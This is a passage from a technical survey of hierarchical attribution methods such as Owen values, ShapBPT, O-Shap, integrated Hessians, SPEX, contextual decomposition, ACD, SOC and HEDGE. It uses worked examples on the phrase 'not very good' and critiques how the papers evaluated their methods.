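Sikdar and colleagues trained three text classifiers, two sizes of XLNet and a version of BERT, on film reviews from two collections and on Yelp reviews. They looked for sentences with negations and displayed their trees. In one review, the opening "Though everything might be literate and smart" is coloured as positive, but the colour turns negative when the group expands to include the complaint that follows.

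The IDG paper presents only examples, and without a count over many sentences, nobody can tell how often the colours are wrong. The paper objects to tests that delete words because these run the model on inputs unlike its training data, and it lists IDG as the only one of six methods that avoids such inputs. But IDG computes gradients at mixtures of embeddings, most of which correspond to no real text, so the objection applies to IDG as well.

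Their main example also shows how little the interactions add. In "Frenetic but not really funny", the values of "not", "really" and "funny" are 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453, while the value of "not really funny" is 0.454. Every other phrase in the sentence also equals the sum of its parts to within about 0.001. This is probably because each token has 768 embedding dimensions, each with its own dividend. These thousands of terms all count in full once their signs are removed, but the positive and negative contributions within a phrase's own IDG cancel. The values in this example are therefore little more than word scores added up along a parse tree, with a sign on each phrase.

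### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen proposed a different way to respect groups in 1977. The Owen value adds features one at a time, as the Shapley value does, but it allows only orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. For feature $i$ in a group $G$ with $g$ members, one of $m$ groups in total, it is

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T} \sum_{K} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!} \left[ v(Q_T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_T \cup K) \right]$$

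$T$ runs over the sets of other groups that can arrive before $G$, and $Q_T$ contains all the features in those groups. $K$ runs over the sets of other members of $G$ that can come before $i$. The two fractions are the usual Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order within $G$.

There are three ways to divide "not very good" into a pair and a single word. Each allows four of the six orders.

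| Groups | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| {not}, {very, good} | −3.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| {not, very}, {good} | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| {not, good}, {very} | −3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| No groups (Shapley value) | −3.17 | −0.17 | +0.33 |

The model and the input are the same in every row, but "good" scores +0.5 or 0 depending on which words we group. With {very, good} as a group, "good" contributes −2, −1, +3 and +2 in the four permitted orders, which average +0.5. With {not, very} as a group, "good" has to come first or last, and its contributions of +2, +2, −2 and −2 average 0. The Shapley value here is the average of the scores from the three groupings, because each of the six orders fits exactly two of them.

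An Owen value therefore depends on both the model and the grouping. Someone could make "good" look irrelevant by grouping "not" with "very", so the grouping needs a justification that does not depend on the scores.

The Owen value keeps completeness and the dummy axiom. Naudot and colleagues also list weak anonymity, under which renaming the features changes nothing if the groups keep the same members under their new names. Symmetry no longer holds across groups. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if three features are all present. The features are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because each group gets half and the first group's half is split equally between features 1 and 2.

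When the members of a group must arrive consecutively, their scores add up to the score the group gets as a single player. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) calls this the quotient game property. It holds because, in every permitted order, the members' separate changes add up to the change their whole group makes. With {very, good} as a group, the words' scores of 0 and +0.5 add up to the +0.5 for "very good" as one player. The Shapley values of the two words add up to only +0.17, so a display that combined them with a phrase score of +0.5 would be inconsistent.

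*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) claims a stronger guarantee. Its axiom says that if adding a group to any collection of other whole groups changes nothing, every member of that group scores 0. The paper claims that only the Owen value satisfies this axiom and three others, but the Owen value can violate this one. Suppose a model outputs 1 when feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, and 0 otherwise. Adding {1, 2} as a group never changes the output. If feature 1 is added first, the features contribute +1 and −1, and if feature 2 is added first, both contribute 0. The Owen values average these two orders, giving +1/2 and −1/2. Only the group's total has to be 0, so a score of 0 for a region doesn't show that its parts had no effect.

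### Many levels and the partition explainer

In a tree with many levels, the same restriction applies at every level, so the members of each group must arrive together. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight features, which we can picture as image tiles. Suppose tile 1 forms a pair with tile 2, this pair joins tiles 3 and 4, and these four join tiles 5 to 8. When tile 1 arrives, tile 2, the pair 3–4 and the block 5–8 are each either wholly present or wholly absent. That leaves eight situations to average, each with a weight of 1/8, compared with 128 situations for the Shapley value.

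SHAP, a widely used Python library for Shapley values, applies this idea in its partition explainer. Its documentation calls the results Owen values, but a contributor on GitHub argues that the correct name for the version with many levels is the Winter value. Both names are useful for searching the literature.

The procedure works from the top of the tree downwards. With the tree that joins "very" and "good" first, it explains "not very good" as follows:

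1. Run the model on the baseline and on the full input. The outputs are 0 and −3, so the whole phrase has a score of −3.
2. Split the phrase into "not" and "very good" and run the model on each part alone. The outputs are −1 and +3. "Not" changes the output by −1 when it arrives first and by −6 when it arrives second, an average of −3.5. "Very good" averages +0.5.
3. Split the group with the largest score among those that can still be split. "Very good" needs two more runs with "not" absent and two with "not" present, because its words may act differently in the two cases.
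4. Stop when every feature is separate or the budget of model runs is exhausted. Divide the score of any group that is still whole equally among its members.

Stopping after step 2 gives "very" and "good" +0.25 each, whereas splitting the pair gives them 0 and +0.5. Equal scores across a region may therefore mean only that the budget ran out before the method split it. Because the method chooses groups by their score, it can also leave a region whole when the region's parts have large opposite effects that total near 0.

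On a balanced tree with $d$ levels of splits and $n = 2^d$ features, the recursion takes $2(4^d - 1)/3$ runs after the first two, or about two thirds of $n^2$.

| Features | Runs with a balanced tree | Runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 1,024 | 699,052 | About $10^{308}$ |

Even with this large reduction, an image of 128 by 128 pixels would take about 179 million runs. Rashid and colleagues therefore limit each image to between 100 and 1,000 runs, which is too few to split most groups.

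SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook advises against leaving credit on whole groups of columns in tabular data. Group credit makes sense for a stretch of text or a patch of an image, but two columns that share a branch of the tree may have very different effects. The library's exact and permutation explainers can follow the same tree and still score every column separately. All three explainers agree if the number of model evaluations is unlimited.

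### ShapBPT

For images, SHAP's partition explainer cuts the picture in half along its longer side, then cuts each half again, and so on. The position of the cuts doesn't depend on what is in the picture. If an early cut passes through an object, the procedure has to split both halves further to find the object's outline, and each further level roughly quadruples the number of model runs.

Rashid and colleagues replace the grid with a binary partition tree, a structure that dates from work on the MPEG-7 multimedia standard. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance:

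$$\mathrm{dist} = C^2 \cdot A \cdot \sqrt{P}$$

$C^2$ is the sum of the squared ranges of red, green and blue in the merged region, $A is the region's area and $P$ is its perimeter. Regions of the same uniform colour have a distance of 0 and merge first. The area keeps the tree roughly balanced, and the perimeter discourages ragged shapes. ShapBPT then runs the recursion described above on this tree.

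Rashid and colleagues tested the formula on 100 photographs, with a budget of 100 model runs each, and measured how well the best-scoring pixels overlapped with the objects' true outlines. Leaving colour out of the formula cut the best overlap by 24.4%, while leaving out the perimeter cut it by 3.8%.

They then compared ShapBPT with the grid and with other methods on seven tasks, including photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts. ShapBPT generally did best. But on ordinary photographs with the classifier ResNet-50, the grid did slightly better when they added pixels in order of score, while ShapBPT did better when they removed them.

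One of the seven tasks replaces the network with a formula that outputs the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. The correct scores are therefore equal for all the object's pixels and 0 for the rest. The formula has no interactions between pixels, so with an unlimited budget the grid and the colour tree would produce identical scores. ShapBPT's lead on this task can only come from finding the outline in fewer runs. The task favours a colour tree because most objects differ in colour from their surroundings, but a real network may rely on part of an object or on its background.

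Rashid and colleagues also showed four photographs to 20 graduate students and asked them to rank four unlabelled heatmaps by how helpful each was for understanding the prediction.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's grid | 6% | 3.24 |

Grad-CAM highlights the areas that a late layer of the network responds to, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly masked segments. The students' preference for ShapBPT over the grid is statistically clear. Against Grad-CAM and LIME, the p-values were 0.079 and 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The students said they liked the crisp, clean maps. Their comments are evidence that the maps look plausible, but a tree that follows visible edges will produce crisp maps whether or not the network uses those edges.

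### O-Shap

Zhou and colleagues also begin with visible edges, but they use the model to decide which segments to merge. An edge detector outlines the initial segments. They then show the model each segment with the rest of the picture masked and record the score. They merge neighbouring segments with similar scores and repeat the process, typically for four or five levels, until the whole picture is one segment. Finally, they compute Owen values on the resulting tree.

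The aim is consistency between levels. If the model recognises a dog in a small segment, it should also recognise one in any larger segment that contains it. A grid can violate this by merging the dog's face with a cluttered background. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that their tree cannot, but the proof assumes that a merged segment's score is about the average of its parts' scores. A classifier for pictures of a single bird might break this assumption by responding strongly to each of two birds alone but weakly to both together. The procedure would merge the two segments because their scores are similar, and the larger segment would lose the label.

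Similar scores are also a poor sign that parts work together. In the three-word example, "not", "very" and "good" alone score −1, 0 and +2. The scores of "not" and "very" are closer than those of "very" and "good", so this rule would merge "not" with "very", the grouping in which "good" has an Owen value of 0.

On photographs with object outlines, Zhou and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50. They include h-SHAP, an earlier and faster hierarchical method.

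| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-SHAP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.142 |
| Concentration of scores on the object | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.503 |
| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.365 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 | 1.25 |

O-Shap scores clearly highest on the outline measure, only slightly highest on concentration, and lower than both SHAP and h-SHAP on the box measure. All three measures compare the heatmap with a person's idea of where the object is. Zhou and colleagues also describe a test that alters features and measures the change in the prediction, but their results table has no figures for it.

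They compare their tree with a grid and with superpixels only visually, on six images, so we can't tell from their numbers how much of the improvement comes from the tree. Neither 2026 paper tests the other's method.

### Where the tree should come from

For short texts, the phrases in a parse tree are the natural groups to start with, while long prompts need larger units. The tree joins "very" to "good" before adding "not", readers recognise its phrases, and an analyst can't easily adjust it to improve the scores. But parsers make mistakes on informal writing, and a classifier may not combine words as the grammar does. The tree also has no small group containing the matching names in a claim and its evidence, the kind of group Sun's fact-checking example required.

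For photographs, colour regions are a better choice than a grid when only a few model evaluations are possible. Rashid and colleagues' results support this across several networks, at least for finding whole objects. The benefit is probably smaller where colour is uninformative, as in a scan with faint tissue boundaries. Colour also fails to capture combinations of separate objects. In Singh and colleagues' hockey photograph, the classifier combined the skates with the puck, but a tree built from colour need not join them early. Finding such combinations requires a tree derived from the model's behaviour.

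For tables, Miroshnikov and colleagues group columns that are statistically dependent, joining the most dependent ones first. They measure dependence with the maximal information coefficient, which also detects curved relationships that ordinary correlation misses.

The strongest argument for fixing groups in advance concerns columns that carry the same information. Suppose a table contains an applicant's salary twice, once from the application form and once from the employer, and the two always agree. One model uses only the first column and another uses only the second, so they make the same prediction for every real applicant. Shapley software commonly replaces an absent column with values from other records, without checking that they fit the columns still present. It then gives all the credit to the form in one model and to the employer in the other. If a bank retrained its model, the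 credit could move from one column to the other while the bank's decisions stayed the same. If the two columns are scored as one group, salary gets the same score in both models.

An alternative is to fill in absent columns only with values that fit the present ones. This usually gives different scores and is hard to compute with many columns. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same group scores if the groups are independent of one another, so in that case the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. Real groups are rarely fully independent, and when they aren't, the scores agree only approximately.

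Grouping also saves time. With 20 columns in five groups of four, calculating the Owen values for one group's members requires at most 256 combinations of columns, compared with over a million for exact Shapley values. For larger groups, *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) estimates such values by randomly sampling other groups, members of the same group and background records.

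But dependence in the data is different from interaction in the model. This tree will keep two columns apart if they are unrelated in the data, even if the model multiplies them. If the model simply adds two dependent columns, grouping them hides two good separate scores. People who know the data can supply their own grouping when they have better reasons for it. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* introduces a coalition explainer for this purpose.

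Whatever the source of the tree, the analyst should choose it before seeing any scores, publish it with the scores, and repeat the calculation with another reasonable tree. In the three-word example, the score for "not" stays between −3.5 and −3 under all three groupings, so its strong negative effect does not depend on the choice of tree. The score for "good" ranges from 0 to +0.5, so reporting only one value would be hard to justify.

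## Building the hierarchy from the model's behaviour

A tree based on grammar, colour or correlated columns can miss the combinations that a model relies on. To find those, an analyst has to measure how features act together and build the tree from the measurements.

### The interaction between two words

Measuring how two features act together takes four runs of the model: with both features, with each one alone and with neither. If the features in $S$ are present in all four runs, the interaction between $i$ and $j$ is

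$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The result is 0 if adding $i$ has the same effect whether or not $j$ is there. In the three-word example, "very" and "good" interact at 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = +1 when "not" is absent. When "not" is present, the outputs are −3, −1, −2 and −1, so the interaction is −3 + 1 + 2 − 1 = −1.

| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Average |
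|---|---|---|---|
| very, good | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| not, good | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| not, very | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The last column is the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction over the possible contexts. With $n$ features it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\, \Delta_{ij}(S)$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other features. With three words there are only two contexts, each with a weight of 1/2.

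The index of 0 for "very" and "good" is misleading in the same way as the Shapley value of +0.33 for "good". The model combines the two words, since "very" raises "good" from +2 to +3 and lowers "not good" from −2 to −3, but these effects cancel in the average. A reader who saw only the index would conclude that the model treats the words separately. Reporting the values in each context is safer, but a pair in a 20-word sentence has 262,144 contexts.

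### Integrated Hessians

For a network with gradients, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid listing contexts by applying IG twice. The IG score of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so IG can divide that score among all the features. The share that goes to feature $j$ measures how much $j$ affected the importance of $i$. For two different features it is

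$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

The second derivative in the integral measures how the slope for $x_i$ changes as $x_j$ rises. The table of all these derivatives is the Hessian, so the method is called integrated Hessians. Each feature also has a term with itself, $\Gamma_{ii}$, equal to its IG score minus its interactions with the other features. All the terms add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

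For $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the mixed second derivative is 1 and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are both 0.5. Both IG scores are 1, which leaves 0.5 for each of $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$. The single-feature terms therefore receive half of the total attribution of 2. Janizek and colleagues interpret $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the feature's main effect, but here neither feature has any effect without the other. The four-run formula assigns the full 2 to the interaction.

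Integrated Hessians are still useful for breaking down a puzzling IG score. The results below are for the three-word example, using the polynomial from the section on axioms. Each row adds up to the word's IG score.

| | with not | with very | with good | IG score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1.97 | −0.22 | −0.97 | −3.17 |
| very | −0.22 | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| good | −0.97 | +0.03 | +1.28 | +0.33 |

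The last row shows that "good" contributes +1.28 by itself and −0.97 through its interaction with "not", a distinction missing from the single score of +0.33.

The method doesn't work directly on ReLU networks. They consist of flat pieces joined at bends, so the second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the bends, where it doesn't exist. Without retraining the network, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function, $\frac{1}{b}\log(1 + e^{bz})$, which rounds off the bend. Softplus follows the ReLU more closely when $b$ is larger, but their bound on the number of integration points for a one-layer network grows with $b^2$. The interactions are computed on the smoothed network, so the analyst should check that its output is close to the original network's.

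DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, classed the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" interacted positively. A simpler convolutional network classed it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions, such as "movie" with "bad", were mostly negative. In another review, several negative adjectives interacted positively with one another because of saturation. Once one adjective has made the sentence negative, another has less effect.

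The method also helped explain a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The drug Venetoclax had the highest attributions, but they varied between samples. Part of the variation came from a strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and separate experimental data confirmed that the two work less well together.

On networks with 5, 50 and 500 features, integrated Hessians were slower than other methods when there were few features and faster when there were many. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features. However, integrated Hessians score only pairs and single features, so the three-way interaction in "not very good" is counted in the scores for the pairs and the single words.

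### Finding a few interactions among hundreds of features

Larger groups are hard to search because there are so many. A 100-word text has over 75 million groups of five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few matter. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", word-by-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although masking "never" makes the sentence negative. SPEX reports the pair as one interaction.

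It works with the Fourier transform of the model's outputs, which has one coefficient for each group $T$:

$$\hat{v}(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S)$$

A coefficient compares the runs in which an even number of the group's members are present with those in which an odd number are. In the three-word example, the largest coefficients are 1.5 for {not} and −1 for {not, good}. Together with the average output of −0.25, they predict all eight outputs to within 0.75 and account for 95% of the variation. The coefficient for {very, good} is 0 because it also averages over contexts.

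SPEX chooses its masks so that each batch of runs adds many coefficients together. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, further runs with shifted masks show which group it belongs to. The shifts follow an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. The method scales to about 1,000 features. The recovered coefficients predicted the outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than word-by-word methods did.

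For 100 features, however, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using another regularity. When a group has one of the largest coefficients, the groups formed by dropping one member usually do too. This held for more than 80% of such smaller groups in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the full set's accuracy.

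The shortcut could fail when a group matters but its smaller parts do not. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding either word does not change the output on average over the other word, so a decision tree that splits on one word at a time gains nothing by splitting on either one first.

Two papers support the assumption that few interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3–5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of a prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds similar concentration in a dozen models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. But even 3% can be too many to take in at a glance. Ten words have 1,024 possible groups, and 3% of these is about 31. A tree narrows the selection further, because a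 tree over ten words has only nine places where groups join.

### Contextual decomposition

To build a tree from the model's behaviour, we need a score for any phrase that might become part of the tree. Contextual decomposition (CD) computes this score without removing any words. James Murdoch and colleagues introduced CD in 2018 for LSTMs, which are networks that read text one word at a time. Singh and colleagues extended it to other architectures.

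CD splits the value of every unit into $\beta$, the part that comes from the chosen phrase, and $\gamma$, everything else. At the input, $\beta$ contains the phrase's embeddings and $\gamma$ contains the embeddings of the other words. Each layer has a rule for passing on $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which always add up to the unit's actual value.

| Layer | New $\beta$ | New $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with weights $W$ and constant $b$ | $W\beta$ plus a share of $b$ | $W\gamma$ plus the rest of $b$ |
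| ReLU | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$ |
| Max-pooling | $\beta$ of the unit with the largest total | $\gamma$ of the same unit |

The phrase's share of the constant is $|W\beta| / (|W\beta| + |W\gamma|)$. Max-pooling layers, common in image networks, keep only the largest value from a set of units.

Suppose "very good" sends +2 to a unit, "not" sends −6, and the constant is 2. The unit's value before the ReLU is −2.

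1. In the linear layer, the phrase gets a quarter of the constant because it supplies 2 of the 8 in absolute terms. So $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = -4.5$.
2. The ReLU turns −2 into 0. The new $\beta$ is ReLU(2.5) = 2.5, and $\gamma$ must be −2.5 to make the total 0. The unit is off, but CD still records that the phrase pushed it up and "not" pushed it down.
3. Suppose a max-pooling layer compares this unit, with its total of 0, with another that has $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$. The other unit has the larger total, 3, so the layer passes on 1 and 2. The phrase's 2.5 is lost because the full input did not select that unit.

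At the last layer, $\beta$ is the phrase's score. The calculation costs about as much as one ordinary run of the model.

The rules are design choices that don't follow from axioms. Murdoch's version divides a non-linear step by averaging the phrase's effect when the rest of the input is present and when it is absent, which is a Shapley value for two players. For the unit above, that gives the phrase +1 instead of +2.5. Singh and colleagues changed the rules for ReLUs and constants because an algorithm close to the original performed poorly on deep image networks.

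### Merging from the bottom

Singh and colleagues use CD in an algorithm called agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds a tree by merging.

1. Score every single feature with CD and put the features in a queue.
2. Take the highest-ranked groups from the queue and add them to the tree. A setting controls how close to the top a group has to be.
3. For each group taken, form candidates by adding one neighbour, such as the next word in a sentence or an adjacent patch of an image.
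4. Rank the candidates by interaction score, the difference between the score of the combined group and the scores of the groups that formed it, as Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, later defined it.
5. Repeat until the tree contains every word. For images, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge the remaining patches one by one.

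The algorithm works with any method of scoring groups. If each phrase in the three-word example is scored alone, the interaction between "not" and "very" is −1 − (−1) − 0 = 0, and the interaction between "very" and "good" is 3 − 0 − 2 = +1. So the algorithm merges "very" and "good" first, and then adds "not".

```
not very good    −3    (interaction −5)
├── not          −1
└── very good    +3    (interaction +1)
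    ├── very      0
    └── good     +2
```

The three word scores and the two interactions add up to −1 + 0 + 2 + 1 − 5 = −3, the output for the whole phrase.

A tree like this can locate an error. In one negative film review, "a great ensemble cast" couldn't "lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". ACD correctly gave the praise a positive score and the complaint a negative one. The score became wrongly positive only when the two parts merged, so the error lay in how the LSTM combined them, which word scores alone could not have shown.

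### ACD's experiments

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on an LSTM for film reviews, a small handwritten-digit classifier and the image network VGG-16. All three are much simpler than current language models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Eleven graduate students saw explanations of two predictions from each network and from a copy damaged by shuffling some of its weights, and had to pick the more accurate network. One prediction was right only in the intact network and the other only in the damaged one, so the students couldn't choose by counting correct answers. Each student made 36 comparisons, covering ACD, plain CD, IG and occlusion.

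On film reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over IG and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD was not, so there is no firm evidence that adding the tree helped students more than the phrase scores alone. On digits, all the methods performed similarly. On ImageNet photographs, only ACD beat chance, but its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). With eleven students and three pairs of examples for each condition, the study could detect only large differences.

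The students also ranked the explanations by how much they increased trust in the model. ACD clearly ranked first on reviews and photographs. Every prediction in this part was correct, so the ranking can't show whether ACD also increases trust in wrong predictions.

Singh and colleagues also tested ACD with adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to change a network's prediction. They ranked the pixels of digit images by when each pixel joined the tree, and correlated the rankings from before and after each attack. Across five kinds of attack, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.76 for ACD and 0.13 to 0.26 when occlusion scores replaced CD scores in the same algorithm. They conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of the image and ignores noise. But the attacks did change the network's prediction, so an explanation that changes little may be missing whatever caused the change.

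### Two requirements for phrase scores

Jin and colleagues asked which properties a phrase score needs before a tree built from it can show how a model combines words. They propose two:

- **Non-additivity.** A phrase's score must be able to differ from the sum of its words' scores. Otherwise every interaction in the tree is 0.
- **Context independence.** A phrase's score must stay the same when the words around it change. An interaction is the difference between a combined score and two separate ones, so if the score of "very good" already includes the effect of "not", the difference no longer measures what happens when they join.

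Occlusion fails context independence because it gives "very good" a score of −2 in "not very good" and +3 when it stands alone. CD also fails, although it is meant to isolate the phrase. If "not" in the worked unit is replaced with a milder word that sends −2 instead of −6, the phrase still sends +2, but its share of the constant rises from a quarter to a half, so $\beta$ rises from 2.5 to 3. Under Murdoch's rule, $\beta$ rises from 1 to 2.

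### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to average over many contexts. Their sampling and occlusion algorithm (SOC) scores a phrase as follows:

1. Remove the words near the phrase, ten in their main experiments.
2. Have a small language model, trained on the same kind of text, fill the gap with plausible words. Do this 20 times.
3. For each version, run the classifier with the phrase and again with padding in its place.
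4. Average the 20 differences.

In symbols, for a phrase $p$ with sampled surroundings $\hat{c}_1, \ldots, \hat{c}_K$,

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ s(p, \hat{c}_k) - s(\text{padding}, \hat{c}_k) \big]$$

Here $s$ is the classifier's output, and any words further away stay as they were.

For example, suppose the language model puts "not" before "very good" in two of the 20 versions and a neutral word in the other 18. Removing "very good" then changes the output by −2 twice and by +3 eighteen times, so its score is +2.5. Occlusion in the original sentence gives −2. With a language model trained on harsher reviews, "not" might appear in half of the versions, and the score would be +0.5. The SOC score therefore depends much less on one sentence, but it now depends on the language model too. In long reviews, words more than ten places away can still affect the score.

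A related algorithm, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), does the averaging inside the network. At each non-linear step, it computes how much the unit's output falls without the phrase's part $\beta$ and averages this over the sampled contexts. SCD needs access to the network's layers, while SOC needs only the network's outputs.

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on SST-2, a collection of film reviews in which people rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. They correlated the methods' phrase scores with these ratings, which the classifiers had not seen.

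| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Phrase shown alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| CD | 0.31 | 0.47 |

GradSHAP, a relative of IG that averages over several baselines, is additive and so fails Jin and colleagues' first requirement. Yet on BERT it matched SCD and clearly beat ACD. CD wasn't designed for attention layers like BERT's, and Janizek and colleagues note that extending it to them isn't straightforward. This could explain ACD's low score on BERT, but not its even lower score on the LSTM.

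GradSHAP probably did well partly because most phrases in a review contain no negation or contrast, so adding up their words' scores gives roughly the right sentiment. A correlation over all phrases is therefore a poor test of how well a method handles the minority that trees are meant to explain. A better comparison would use only phrases whose human rating differs sharply from the sum of their words' ratings.

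These correlations also measure plausibility. The ratings record what people think a phrase means, but a classifier may have learned something else. If BERT ignored "not" in certain phrases, a faithful method would show this and correlate less well with the ratings. Jin and colleagues had no phrase ratings for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two people or organisations are connected. They instead compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear model, which measures agreement with a different model.

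### Splitting from the top

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which builds its tree in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it into smaller pieces.

1. For every possible cut in every current span of text, compute the interaction between the two sides. The measure is the Shapley interaction index, with spans as players and only the two nearest spans as context.
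2. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
3. Score each new span by showing it to the model alone. Its score is the output for the predicted class minus the highest output for any other class.
4. Repeat until every span is a single word.

On "not very good", HEDGE and ACD produce different trees because HEDGE cuts where the interaction between the parts is lowest, while ACD merges the neighbours whose score rises most when they are joined. The predicted class is negative, so the outputs in the table change sign. The interaction is then +5 between "not" and "very good" and +4 between "not very" and "good". HEDGE makes the second cut, so its tree contains "not very" as a group and never shows "very good". This is also the grouping in which "good" has an Owen value of 0. Both rules are reasonable, so saying that a tree comes from "the model's interactions" doesn't specify how it was built.

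"Not" and "good" are the strongest pair in the example, with an interaction index of −4. Neither method can group them as a pair, because "very" stands between them and both methods form groups only from contiguous text. *PE* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of HEDGE and notes that HE, a successor without this restriction, is slow.

Chen and colleagues report that HEDGE beat seven other methods in deletion tests on two collections of film reviews. These tests used only the scores of single words at the bottom of the tree, so they don't test the tree itself. A separate measure, cohesion, tests phrases by the average fall in the model's confidence when the words of the top-scoring phrase are scattered at random through the sentence. For the LSTM, the fall on short reviews was 0.020 for HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 for ACD's. On long reviews the falls were 0.050 and 0.038, so HEDGE's lead was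 about one percentage point at most.

Chen and colleagues also showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the top phrase from each of 100 reviews and asked them to guess the LSTM's prediction. The workers guessed correctly for 89% of the reviews with HEDGE, 85% with LIME and 68% with ACD. LIME scores only single words, so the gain from using phrases was four reviews out of 100. When the workers used HEDGE's phrases to guess the predictions of BERT, the most accurate classifier in the study, they were right for 75% of the reviews. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. BERT may also have relied on combinations of words that don't fit in a five-word phrase, the longest the workers saw.

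### What splitting and merging cost

A 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases. ACD scores each phrase at most once, and a CD score takes about as much computation as one run of the model, so ACD needs at most the equivalent of 210 runs. HEDGE examines 19 cuts in the first round, 18 in the second and so on, for a total of 190. Each cut takes 4 to 16 runs, depending on the number of neighbouring spans, so HEDGE needs at most about 3,000 runs if the software reuses none of them. SOC with 20 samples takes 40 runs per phrase, or about 1,560 for the 39 nodes of a ready-made parse tree.

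Much of the difference in computation between merging and cutting comes from the scoring method. HEDGE's index could also guide merging, and if both used it, merging should need less computation. Joining two spans affects at most four of the remaining pairs, so the software could reuse most of its earlier results. A cut near the middle of a long text changes the context for nearly every later cut.

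Chen and colleagues prefer splitting because they find it more accurate. They argue that merging, which starts with many small spans, makes larger errors in its early interaction scores and that these errors then accumulate. Their evidence is one example sentence, "a waste of good performance", in which splitting kept "waste of good" together and merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the top of the hierarchy. But errors can accumulate in splitting too, since words separated by a wrong first cut stay apart at every later step. The choice between splitting and merging matters less than access to the model. CD needs the network's internal values, so only methods that work from outputs, such as SOC and HEDGE, can be used on a model behind an API.

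### Context independence against completeness

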